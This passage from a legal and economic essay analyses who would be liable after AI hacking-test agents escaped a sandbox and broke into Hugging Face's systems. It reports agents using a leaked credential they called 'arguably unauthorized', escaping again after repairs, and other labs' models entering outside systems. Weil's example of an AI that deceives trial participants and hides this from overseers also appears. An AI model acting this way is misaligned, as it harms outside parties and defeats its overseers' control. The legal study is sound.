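Under a deliberate-misconduct rule, Hugging Face would have to show that somebody at OpenAI intended the break-in or knowingly took an unjustified risk of one. The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires even more, because each of its main offences involves a particular state of mind. The Act carries criminal penalties and lets victims sue for some losses.

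| Offence | State of mind about the access or transmission | State of mind about the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information, (a)(2) | Intentional access without authorisation | None specified |
| Computer fraud, (a)(4) | Knowing access without authorisation | Intent to defraud |
| Damage by transmitting code, (a)(5)(A) | Knowing transmission | Intent to cause damage |
| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | Intentional access without authorisation | Recklessness |
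| Damage and loss, (a)(5)(C) | Intentional access without authorisation | None specified |

OpenAI's staff wanted the agents to hack targets inside the sandbox. If, as the company reports, nobody there linked the agents to Hugging Face until 20 July, no human at OpenAI intentionally accessed Hugging Face's computers or sent code to damage them. The agents' recorded reasoning would look damning if a person had written it. One agent wrote that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized". But a court would have to set a new precedent to treat an agent's reasoning as OpenAI's intent.

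Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, still see a plausible case under the reckless-damage clause. They argue that a company takes a known risk if it disables safeguards on a highly capable hacking model and leaves it a restricted route to the outside. That might well be reckless, but recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access itself must still be intentional.

The two precedents they cite do not remove this difficulty, because both involved deliberate acts, while OpenAI meant to keep its agents contained. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, who wrote a self-copying program to enter other people's computers. It spread through university and military computers and did more damage than he had planned. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court allowed a claim that a remote software update, which Porsche meant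 to send, had damaged a car.

A prosecutor could try to prove wilful blindness instead. As Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) explains, a defendant who consciously avoids confirming incriminating facts can count as knowing them. Under the Supreme Court's 2011 test, the defendant must have believed the fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it. OpenAI's responders may have drawn the wrong conclusions, but they investigated the alarms in June and July rather than refusing to look.

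Ryan Calo, who co-directs the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, does not think a criminal case would be likely to succeed. Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company or individual "would have to be at least reckless", which he explained as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. His description is closer to knowledge than to recklessness as lawyers usually define it. OpenAI would be somewhat more exposed under the usual definition, but a prosecutor would still have to prove intentional access.

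Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that hacking laws could sometimes fall short because prosecutors must prove intent, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He said legislators wrote that standard for human offenders. He pointed to state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices as alternatives, and encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. The Hawley–Murphy bill would address the problem of proving intent by changing the hacking statute.

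Intent would be no easier to prove in a civil suit under the present statute, because the victim has to prove one of the same offences. The statute also expressly bars civil claims for the negligent design of software. Intent is easier to prove when a company wants its agent to access the other company's system. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI browser shopped on Amazon's site with customers' passwords, and won a preliminary injunction. Alston & Bird notes that the court relied heavily on evidence that the visits continued after Amazon had expressly withdrawn permission. In late July, Perplexity's appeal was pending and the injunction was on hold.

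A statute could impose liability for recklessness without requiring intentional access. Hugging Face would then have to show that someone at OpenAI was aware of a substantial and unjustified risk that the agents would attack an outsider. The responders of 27 June come closest to meeting that standard, because they knew that agents were moving through the network in a way nobody had planned and let the test continue. But they may have believed that the agents were still confined to OpenAI's own systems. The team that saw forbidden internet access in May and the leaders who dealt with the July outage each knew a different part of what had happened. A jury could find recklessness on these facts, but OpenAI would have a credible defence.

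Anthropic would have an even stronger defence. If its staff sincerely believed that the test environments had no internet connection, they did not knowingly risk an intrusion, no matter how easily they could have checked.

### How one accident makes the next one reckless

The same defence would be much weaker for a lab that repeated the mistake today. Calo told a news programme that proving somebody could have anticipated such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". A developer's own record also matters. Alston & Bird expect prosecutors to struggle to prove intent when an agent does something nobody anticipated, but their analysis assumes that the same agent or model hasn't caused a similar incident. Ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could also change their view.

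Suppose another lab tests hacking agents in October, using a software server that can reach the internet, and the agents break into a bank. Before July, the head of testing could have said that she had never imagined this could happen. Now the bank's lawyers can show that she read OpenAI's report and discussed it with her team. If she went ahead without checking the server's connection, a jury could infer that she knew about the danger and accepted it. The same precautions that would have been negligent in June may therefore be reckless in October.

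A lab that rebuilds its sandbox after reading the report, and then loses control of an agent through a flaw nobody knew about, isn't reckless, because it hasn't disregarded the risk. The date of the accident also matters. Roll Call reported that AI companies had disclosed several intrusions by the end of September, including some into government websites. An intrusion that took place in June but was disclosed in September isn't evidence that a lab ignored what it could have learned in July.

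A deliberate-misconduct rule therefore tends to leave the first victims of a new kind of accident without compensation, while later victims have a better chance of getting it. Some American states have a similar rule for dogs, under which an owner is strictly liable for a bite only if he had reason to know the dog was dangerous. Such a rule is harder to defend for frontier models than for dogs. A dog's first bite is seldom a disaster, but each generation of models can do things the last one could not, and the first accident of a new kind may also be the worst.

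### Duty and damage

Under a negligence rule, the knowledge of OpenAI's staff would no longer decide the case. Hugging Face might still lose the case, because negligence law seldom covers purely financial loss. A hacked company mostly loses money, because it pays staff to investigate, replace credentials, rebuild servers and reassure customers.

Ramakrishnan considers a model that repeatedly enters a database without destroying anything, forcing the owner to spend heavily on understanding the threat and protecting itself. He concludes that tort law currently offers the owner no redress, and that a court wanting to provide it would have to derive a new duty of care from the hacking statute. Hugging Face is in a somewhat better position because the agents took control of its servers and altered some of its systems. It could argue that this was damage to property, though it is uncertain whether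 a court would agree.

Hugging Face could therefore be unable to recover the cost of investigating and repairing the intrusion. The hacking statute covers that cost only if the access was intentional, and negligence law, which doesn't require intent, may not cover it. The warehouse company doesn't have this problem because its spoiled food is property damage, which negligence law covers.

Ramakrishnan gives several reasons why courts should recognise a wider duty. Many developers have promised governments, including the US government, to guard against models that behave this way, and those governments may have held back from regulation partly because of the promises. A developer is also more closely connected to the wrong than someone who merely taught a future fraudster to write code, because the developer made the agent that did the harm.

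He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023). New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank for negligently supervising an employee who had defrauded an outsider, even though the loss was purely financial. It did so because the bank knew or should have known, from the employee's past behaviour, that he might commit fraud. Hugging Face could make the same argument about agents that had already got online without permission in May. But the decision is weak authority for a Californian court in a case about software, because it comes from another state and concerns a human employee.

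### What reasonable care means in a young industry

If Hugging Face established a duty, it would next have to identify a precaution that a reasonably careful lab would have taken and OpenAI did not. Under Judge Learned Hand's test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L the size of the loss.

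Suppose that pausing the tests to isolate the software server would have cost OpenAI $1 million and removed a 10% chance of an intrusion causing $50 million in damage. The expected loss of $5 million exceeds the cost of pausing, so a careful lab would have paused. Nobody has reliable figures for the real case. Judges also seldom give jurors the formula, and normally ask them what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances.

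In an older industry, the claimant would answer that question largely by showing what similar firms do, but frontier labs have little settled practice for containing agents that can hack this well. Security specialists consulted for IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) thought OpenAI's report left open which standards and controls the industry should adopt. OpenAI could also point out that Anthropic, Meta and Google have reported similar incidents, and argue that it was no more careless than its rivals.

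Courts would give that argument some weight, but they do not let an industry set its own legal standard. The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which tugboats towed coal barges into a storm that a radio weather forecast would have warned their crews about. Few tug companies supplied working radio receivers at the time. Hand, who also wrote that judgment, held the tugs' owners responsible because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution. This matters especially for frontier AI, where a handful of fiercely competing companies would otherwise decide how much care the law could demand of them.

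OpenAI already had at least one precaution available. It acknowledges in its technical report that the system-level guardrails in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off filters that stop a model from hacking, because they would have defeated the test's purpose. But a monitor that only stops agents that have left the sandbox need not affect their scores. Hugging Face's lawyers would ask why OpenAI had left that kind of protection off as well.

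OpenAI would answer that its controls reflected what it understood about the threat at the time, and that the agents exploited flaws that even the software's maker did not know about. It had also repaired the server within two days of finding the compromise. These are good answers to the claim that OpenAI should have discovered the flaws, but they are less persuasive against the claim that it should not have resumed testing with the same kind of server on 7 July, after agents had got online in May and taken over the server in June. On OpenAI's own account of events, Hugging Face would have a strong case on this element.

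Carelessness looks even easier to prove against Anthropic, because the safety of its tests depended on whether the test environment could reach the internet, and checking that takes little effort.

#### Statutes and safety frameworks

Violating a safety statute can help prove negligence, but usually only if the legislature passed the statute to prevent that kind of accident and protect that kind of victim. California presumes negligence if these conditions hold and the violation caused the harm, though the defendant can rebut the presumption. SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, would probably not give Hugging Face this presumption. The safety frameworks it requires address catastrophic risks, defined as those involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage. A developer that ignored its framework might therefore owe the state a penalty but not be presumed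 negligent in a suit by a company that suffered a much smaller loss.

A lab's own safety framework could serve as evidence of negligence. Courts often let jurors see a company's safety rules but generally do not treat them as the legal standard. If they did, a company that promised exceptional care could be worse off than one that promised nothing. Suppose a lab's framework requires staff to stop any test in which an agent leaves its sandbox, and the staff on duty let such a test continue. Jurors may reasonably conclude that the lab knew what precaution was needed and failed to take it. A lab that follows a weak framework can still be negligent.

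OpenAI has tightened its network controls and monitoring since July. Hugging Face could not use these improvements to prove that OpenAI had been careless, because American evidence rules generally prohibit that use of later repairs. Hugging Face could use them for some other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if OpenAI denied it.

### When the model chose the means

Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as the target or planned the way in. Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI* that the usual requirement that harm be foreseeable is hard to apply to agents, because a developer cannot predict the steps an agent will take. Some scholars, including Anat Lior, would have courts describe the risk more generally. On this view, a developer can foresee that some agents will misbehave even if it cannot foresee how. Yao accepts that this may establish a duty of care, but thinks it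 leaves courts without a way to divide fault among a developer, a user and anyone else involved.

Dividing fault is less of a problem here, because OpenAI both built the agents and ran them. Courts commonly hold defendants liable for harm that came about in an unexpected way if the general type of harm was foreseeable. As in the warehouse case, a lab that was testing its agents' ability to hack would struggle to argue that hacking was unforeseeable. One of OpenAI's teams had also already seen agents get online, which would weaken any claim that the company did not expect it.

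A developer might argue that the agent's decision broke the chain of causation, as a stranger's crime sometimes does. In California, AB 316 has barred the simplest form of this argument since January 2026. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute does not make developers strictly liable. OpenAI could still dispute foreseeability and causation, or argue that others were partly at fault.

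AB 316 would probably be of little use to a claimant under a deliberate-misconduct rule. OpenAI could argue that the claimant had failed to prove that anyone at the company knew of the risk, without needing to blame the agents. Developers would be more tempted to blame the AI under a negligence rule, so barring that defense would be more useful.

Hugging Face would also have to show that reasonable care would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI concedes only that it could have responded earlier. The agents found a new way out within days of the July repairs, which suggests that another similar repair might have failed too. But a careful lab might not let hacking agents reach any server with an internet connection until it can trust its repairs. That precaution would have closed the agents' main route to Hugging Face.

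Even if Hugging Face won, it might not recover its whole loss. The agents exploited weaknesses in its systems, and California reduces compensation in proportion to the claimant's share of the fault. But OpenAI would have to prove that Hugging Face had been careless, and a weakness alone would not prove that, because a company can take reasonable care and still have a flaw that nobody has discovered.

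### Proof from outside a closed lab

Hugging Face can read a 37-page account of what went wrong because OpenAI chose to publish one. Most victims would start with far less information. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered might never have known about it if Anthropic had not reviewed its transcripts. A practical objection to a negligence rule is therefore that outsiders may be unable to prove what happened inside a careless lab, even if the lab is legally liable.

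During a lawsuit, a court can order a lab to hand over documents, but the claimant still needs experts to explain them. Ramakrishnan expects suitable witnesses to be hard to find. People who understand frontier models well enough often work for a lab, or used to and may still own shares in it. Independent testers rely on labs to give them access to models voluntarily, and several of METR's staff previously worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Academics also have reasons to stay on good terms with the industry.

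Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction doctrine". Normally, a claimant who offers no evidence that the defendant was careless loses before a jury can decide the case. Under his doctrine, proof that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way would be enough evidence of breach for the case to reach a jury. The jury could then find the developer negligent without hearing an expert, but it would not have to find negligence.

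Courts already infer negligence from the accident itself in some other cases. If a barrel of flour falls from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, a jury may infer that someone was careless even if nobody saw what happened. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself", and many states have a similar rule for products that plainly malfunction. Some courts ask whether the defendant had exclusive control over the thing that caused the injury. Ramakrishnan thinks this test would help little with AI models, and prefers to ask whether such accidents ordinarily result from negligence by the kind of company being sued.

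He suggests two ways to define a malfunction. A court could ask whether the model did something that would be a serious crime or an intentional tort if a person had done it, or whether it violated users' or outsiders' clear expectations of safety. The Hugging Face break-in would qualify under either definition. Hugging Face could then get the question of breach to a jury by proving that OpenAI's agents had hacked it, which OpenAI admits. Hugging Face would still have to prove duty, causation and damage.

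Inferring carelessness from a break-in is sound when a lab has left its test environment connected to the internet by mistake, but weaker when an agent escapes through a flaw that no human had found. That could happen to a careful lab too, and may happen more often as models improve. But a careful lab could defend itself with its test records and monitoring logs, which the victim doesn't have. Ramakrishnan's doctrine would give the lab a strong reason to produce them, which seems a fair way to deal with the imbalance.

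No comparable shortcut would work under a rule that covered only deliberate misconduct. A break-in can suggest that a lab was careless, but it is poor evidence that anyone there foresaw the danger. The claimant would need much the same internal documents as in a negligence case, plus proof of what particular people knew. The difficulty of seeing inside a closed lab is therefore a reason to make proof easier for claimants rather than to require more of it.

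### Hindsight and misplaced blame

Developers worry, conversely, that jurors will find negligence too readily because they know the break-in happened. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, three quarters of the participants who assessed the risk of a flood in advance thought it too small to justify a precaution. Most of those who learned that the flood had happened judged the failure to take that precaution negligent.

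Jurors in OpenAI's case would be prone to hindsight bias. The company's report picks out the few events that turned out to matter, and jurors would read it knowing what the agents went on to do, which the staff on duty on 27 June did not know. To judge the staff fairly, jurors would have to focus on what the staff could see that day and the burden of stopping the test. Requiring deliberate misconduct would reduce hindsight bias but not remove it, because jurors often decide whether a defendant noticed a risk by asking how obvious it was, and a risk looks more obvious after an accident.

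Jurors may also err in a developer's favour by blaming the AI. In November, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported an experiment on this with 199 people in the United States, recruited online as mock jurors. Each participant judged two of four invented incidents: a fake-kidnapping scam, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the deletion of business data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

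Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks on both accidents, 69 (36%) assigned the AI some fault at least once. Across all participants, the AI was assigned some fault in 97 of the 389 judgments that passed the checks. When participants could no longer blame the AI, they usually didn't shift its whole share to the company that deployed it. In 71 of the 97 judgments (73%), some of the blame went to the user, the victim or both. This is partly arithmetic, because removing the AI and scaling up everyone else's share raises the victim's share too. After the researchers allowed for that, 26 of 95 judgments (27%) still moved blame away from the company.

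The researchers also tested whether jurors adjust their findings to get the victim paid. They told some participants about rules under which a small change in the percentages could decide whether the victim received anything, or whether one defendant had to pay for the other. In this group, 10 of 258 judgments crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. The four rules together made a result favourable to the victim 3.9 percentage points more likely (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6), and none had a clear effect by itself. This is mild evidence against the fear that jurors will find a rich company careless just to make it pay.

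The experiment did not test hindsight, and its participants never deliberated as a group. Its accidents also differ from a laboratory escape, where the developer is the user too. AB 316 can keep a lawyer from arguing that the AI did it, but jurors may still think so. If jurors in a case against OpenAI wanted to blame the agents but could not, Hugging Face would be the obvious party to blame besides OpenAI. In 40 of the 97 judgments, some of the AI's share of the blame moved to the victim.

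### Lawsuits and investigations

The first known lawsuit over the break-in came from a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), rather than from Hugging Face. LASST sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents," the group argued, as quoted by Lotz (2026) in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. LASST accuses OpenAI of violating California's anti-hacking law and of unfair business practices, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately weakened its safeguards and then failed to supervise the agents carefully. An OpenAI spokesperson called the suit "completely without merit".

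The anti-hacking claim faces much the same obstacle as a federal charge, because the Californian offences require the defendant to have acted knowingly. The claim of unfair business practices does not depend on intent in the same way. But LASST was not hacked, so it must show that it suffered a loss of its own. It says it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a sufficient loss in a 2023 case, though OpenAI can dispute that this reasoning applies here.

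The Pulse of NH reports that LASST wants the court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and to order safer development practices. Private claimants cannot recover damages under the unfair-competition statute, so a ruling on that claim would not settle whether a careless developer must compensate the company its agents hacked.

Public authorities are also investigating. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve internal documents, according to Axios. In June, before the break-ins, President Trump had directed the US attorney general to prioritise hacking cases that involve AI. His order does not change what prosecutors have to prove. At the end of July, the law firm Alston & Bird knew of no case on criminal liability under the federal statute when an AI agent hacks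 autonomously. No prosecution over the 2026 break-ins is known.

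## How each standard changes the care a developer takes

A lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in would decide who pays for damage already done. The fault standard also affects future accidents, because a developer that expects to pay for carelessness has a reason to be careful. Harvard's *Legal Theory* gives the example of a safety device that would prevent an injury to a neighbour. An owner who doesn't have to pay for the injury will not install the device, even though society as a whole would gain from it.

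### A model of accidents and precautions

Under Learned Hand's formula, a developer is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. In 1973 the economist John Prather Brown modelled how self-interested people respond to such a rule. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, extended the model, and his *Liability for Accidents* (2005) surveys the results. Suppose a developer spends x on precautions, and p(x) is the probability of an accident that causes harm h. The best level of precaution for society minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of the precautions plus the expected harm that remains.

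An example with invented figures shows how the rules differ. Suppose a developer runs an agent that could get into the cooling systems of thousands of warehouses and destroy $10 billion of food. Without precautions, the chance of this is 2% a year. For $40 million a year, the developer can have a second person check every test environment and someone watch every run, which cuts the chance to 0.5%. For $120 million, it can also pay an outside firm to repeat all the checks, which cuts the chance to 0.4%.

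| Yearly spending on precautions | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's cost, deliberate-misconduct rule | Developer's cost, negligence rule | Developer's cost, strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $200 million | $200 million | Nothing | $200 million | $200 million |
| $40 million | $50 million | $90 million | $40 million | $40 million | $90 million |
| $120 million | $40 million | $160 million | $120 million | $120 million | $160 million |

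Spending $40 million is best for society because it prevents $150 million of expected harm, while spending another $80 million would prevent only $10 million more. A court applying Hand's formula would therefore find a developer negligent if it spent nothing, but not if it spent $40 million.

Under a negligence rule, a developer that spends $40 million on precautions owes nothing even if the disaster happens. That spending saves it $200 million in expected damages, and it has no reason to spend more. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the disaster however careful it was. It also chooses to spend $40 million, because its costs are the same as society's. Under a deliberate-misconduct rule, it owes nothing with or without precautions. If it cares only about money, it spends nothing, and the yearly cost to society is $200 million instead of $90 million.

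This assumes that the developer isn't reckless. If its managers had drawn up the table and still refused to spend $40 million, they would have knowingly run a risk that is hard to justify. If claimants could prove in more than one case in five what the managers knew, the developer's expected damages would exceed $40 million, and it would take the precautions even under a deliberate-misconduct rule. But it could protect itself more cheaply by never estimating the risk. Under a negligence rule, that would be no defence if a reasonable developer would have made the estimate.

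Liability can help prevent honest mistakes because people can choose precautions that make them less likely. Shavell points out that drivers can't control a sneeze or a momentary lapse of attention, but they can control their general habits. Similarly, the engineer left a server off the list by accident, but the lab had chosen not to have a second person read it. A negligence rule gives the lab a reason to pay for a second reader.

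### When victims rarely win or the developer cannot pay

In practice, not every victim with a valid claim would win. Some would never learn which company's agent had harmed them, and others could not find an expert witness. Let q be the fraction of valid claims that succeed. A developer that takes no precautions then expects to pay q × $200 million, so a negligence rule makes it spend $40 million on precautions only if q is above 0.2. If one valid claim in ten succeeded, the developer would expect to pay $20 million a year, which is less than the precautions cost, so it would save money by not taking them.

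A low q can be a reason to doubt that negligence claims do much good, but a deliberate-misconduct rule would make even fewer claims succeed, because claimants would also have to prove what the staff knew. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would raise q, and courts could also raise damages in the cases that succeed. When one claim in ten succeeds, awarding ten times the harm would bring the developer's expected cost back to $200 million. This standard economic argument for punitive damages does not depend on the developer having acted with malice.

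Economists call a defendant judgment-proof if it has too little money to pay for the harm it may cause. Suppose the developer in the example has assets of $1 billion. It can lose no more than that, so a 2% chance of disaster has an expected cost to the developer of $20 million a year, and it will not spend $40 million on precautions. A negligence rule makes the precautions worthwhile for the developer only if it has more than $2 billion, because 2% of $2 billion is $40 million.

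Strict liability requires still more, about $2.7 billion, because a careful developer can still lose everything. Spending $40 million on care only cuts the risk from 2% to 0.5%, whereas under a negligence rule the same spending frees the developer from liability altogether.

Ramakrishnan sees this as a reason to prefer negligence to strict liability for catastrophes. He adds that under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that good safety practice might save the company from bankruptcy, an argument they could not make under strict liability. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of harm. It can spend $10 million, $50 million or $200 million on safety, which would cut the risk from 2% to 1%, 0.5% or 0.1% respectively. He argues that a negligence rule gives the developer a significant incentive to spend $50 million or $200 million.

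He is right about the $50 million programme, provided that courts treat it as the standard of reasonable care. But the $200 million programme, which is best for society, costs more than the developer could expect to lose. Even with no precautions, the developer has only a 2% chance of losing $5 billion, an expected loss of $100 million. A self-interested developer would not buy the $200 million programme under any rule that makes developers pay only after a disaster.

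Liability for catastrophes can still encourage developers to take care. Illinois's SB 3444 would protect careless developers from claims over damage of $1 billion or more. Large companies can pay for or insure against disasters at the lower end of that range, so for them the bill would remove an effective incentive. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor, said that existing insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion.

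### When nobody knows what counts as careful

The example also assumes that the court knows the right level of care and that the developer knows what the court will decide. That is unrealistic in an industry with so few settled practices.

Uncertainty about how a jury will rule can make a developer spend too much. Suppose it takes the $40 million of precautions but fears that a jury may wrongly call it careless. For another $20 million, it could buy audits and paperwork that would not reduce the risk of harm but would certainly satisfy a jury. This is worth doing if the chance of a mistaken verdict is above 40%, because 40% of the $50 million in expected damages is $20 million.

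Uncertainty can also make a developer spend too little on precautions. If juries found against one developer in four regardless of what it had done, carelessness would cost $50 million in expected damages. Taking precautions would cost $52.5 million, including the damages a careful developer would still have to pay, so the developer would save money by being careless.

The effect is different if a court sets the wrong standard and everyone knows it. If courts accept $10 million of customary checks as enough, the developer spends $10 million and stops. If courts demand $120 million of checks, the developer can instead spend $40 million and accept liability for the remaining risk, for a total cost of $90 million. Shavell shows that a standard can be so high that defendants ignore it and choose the best level of care anyway, as they would under strict liability.

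A deliberate-misconduct rule better protects careful developers from mistaken verdicts. Its boundary is vague too, since courts define recklessness differently, but a lab that takes reasonable precautions is seldom close to it. This protection has to be weighed against the precautions that careless developers would then skip. In the example, a developer frightened into spending $120 million costs society $70 million more than the best outcome, while one that spends nothing costs it $110 million more. If the risk without precautions were 1% instead of 2%, spending nothing would cost only $10 million more than the best outcome, and overspending would be the worse mistake. Protecting developers from negligence claims therefore makes most sense if they would leave little risk unaddressed even without the threat of those claims.

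### Whether to deploy at all

A developer decides how often to do something dangerous as well as how carefully to do it. Shavell (1980) found in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* that both rules can produce the right level of care, but that a negligence rule allows too much of the activity itself.

Suppose the agent in the example would earn its developer $60 million a year. The best precautions would cost $40 million and leave $50 million in expected harm, for a total cost to society of $90 million. If nobody else benefits from the agent, the developer should not deploy it. Under strict liability, the developer would have to bear the whole $90 million, so it would not deploy the agent. Under a negligence rule, it would pay only for the precautions, so it would deploy the agent and make a profit of $20 million. Under a deliberate-misconduct rule, it would deploy the agent without precautions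 and earn $60 million, while exposing other people to $200 million of expected harm.

A weakness of the negligence rule is that courts usually examine how a defendant did something, not whether it was worth doing. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a court hearing a car accident case asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. He expects courts to be just as reluctant to ask whether a company should have trained or deployed a model.

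Ramakrishnan disagrees, because a decision to release a model can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would invite punitive damages if it argued that it had released a dangerous model because it could not make the model safer.

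This answer is convincing for a model that is plainly too dangerous to release, but less so for the $60 million deployment. There, the developer took every worthwhile precaution and the case against it depends on comparing two uncertain sums, so a court would probably leave the decision to deploy to the company.

Strict liability also encourages developers to take precautions that courts cannot see. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the mirror, and the equivalent for a lab might be how closely an engineer reads an agent's logs. Strict liability encourages research into new precautions too. Suppose the developer could halve its remaining risk by spending $10 million on a new containment method. Under strict liability it would do the research, because it would save $25 million in expected damages. Under a negligence rule it owes nothing once it takes the established precautions,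 so inventing better ones would not save it any money. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, considers this important because nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI systems reliably safe. He also argues that strict liability is easier for courts to apply, since they don't have to decide what reasonable care requires in a highly technical field.

The main argument against strict liability is that developers do not receive all the benefits of what they build. Suppose the $60 million deployment also saves other people $50 million for which the developer cannot charge. Its total benefit is $110 million against a cost of $90 million, so it should go ahead, but strict liability would still stop it because the developer would receive only $60 million. Weil claims that strict liability, properly applied, would discourage innovation only when the risks exceed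 the expected benefits. That is true only if the developer can collect enough of the benefits.

Weil would therefore subsidise useful AI work. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) also prefers strict liability combined with subsidies to a negligence rule. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change what a model does in a particular case. If a developer must pay whenever someone misuses a truthful answer about medicine doses, it will train the model to refuse too many such questions, however large a grant it receives. Under a negligence rule, the developer would be liable only if answering was unjustified. His reply works well for information that millions of people use safely. It is weaker for an agent that can break into other companies' systems, since the public gains little from letting it run without proper containment.

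### Catastrophes that nobody could compensate

No liability rule can make a developer pay a trillion dollars, and courts might not be working after the worst disasters. Weil therefore proposes making developers pay when a smaller incident could have been much worse.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble finding participants, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its human overseers. The drug causes 100 participants $100,000 of harm each. The jury finds that deploying such a deceptive system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

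Current law would rarely allow this, because punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness. Weil would drop that requirement and allow them in cases of ordinary negligence or strict liability. He thinks claimants are unlikely to prove malice or recklessness in most cases of AI harm, and neither matters for his purpose of charging developers for the risks they impose on others. He would also require developers to carry liability insurance.

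The size of the award is another obstacle. It is 200 times the participants' compensation, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the US Supreme Court said few awards far above nine times would be constitutional. The Court had upheld a much higher multiple in *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did, but that defendant had acted in bad faith. A legislature could remove the recklessness requirement by statute, but not a constitutional limit.

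Weil's idea would change the behaviour of the developer with $1 billion in assets, which takes no precautions under an ordinary negligence rule. If it destroyed $10 billion of food, $9 billion of the loss would go uncompensated. Suppose the same carelessness causes smaller break-ins ten times as often as the disaster, so the chance of one is 20% a year. A court could add $900 million in punitive damages for each break-in, which the developer could just afford. Its expected cost of carelessness would rise from $20 million to $200 million, so it would spend $40 million on precautions.

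The scheme fails if such warnings are rare. If the smaller break-ins were only half as common as the disaster, the developer would have a 1% chance of one each year. Damages that took everything it owned would add only $10 million to its expected cost, and it would still skip the precautions. Weil calculates that with 1,000 warnings for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but he acknowledges that with only ten they would probably not deter the most extreme risks. A developer might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making the catastrophe less likely.

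Jurors would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. Weil answers that regulators make similar estimates when they write safety rules, and that jurors would know more because they would have seen how the system failed. In the AXRP interview, he said the estimates could be rough as long as juries did not consistently err in one direction.

But jurors' errors would not cancel out for a company with limited assets, which would pay too little on average. If jurors overestimated the risk tenfold in the break-in case, they would award $9 billion, but the developer would lose only its $1 billion. If they underestimated it tenfold, they would award $90 million. Weil's proposal is still the most direct answer to uncompensated catastrophes, but it would work best for large companies whose systems fail often in small ways.

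A deliberate-misconduct rule would make a court's power to increase an award largely useless. If nobody was reckless, the participants in the clinical trial could not recover even their $100,000, so the court would have no award to increase.

### The case against paying for carelessness

Developers have reasons to be careful besides liability. A disaster could drive away customers and investors. If it cost the developer in the example more than about $2.7 billion in lost business, the developer would spend the $40 million without any threat of liability. It would also do so if its staff cared enough about other people that it counted each dollar of a stranger's loss as about 27 cents of its own.

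If these motives were strong enough, they would support limiting liability to deliberate misconduct, because negligence claims would prevent no accidents and would only add legal costs. According to Shavell, several estimates put the cost of running the liability system at a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive. He suggests that much car accident litigation may be wasteful, because drivers already fear injury and prosecution. Injured people would still need compensation, but insurance might provide it more cheaply.

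These motives are probably not strong enough at every frontier developer. Customers reward safety best when they are at risk themselves and can tell which company is safer. The warehouse company was not the lab's customer, and the lab's customers may never hear about the warehouse company's spoiled food. Lawsuits are also one way the public learns about carelessness. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that companies fear the harm litigation does to their reputation more than the damages they pay, so concern for reputation may motivate them less without lawsuits. He thinks it would be equally unwise to assume that AI companies act only out of self-interest and to assume that they are much more altruistic than other makers of dangerous products. Good values also protect better against deliberate harm than against oversights, because people who would hate to spoil anyone's food can still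 forget to have a list checked.

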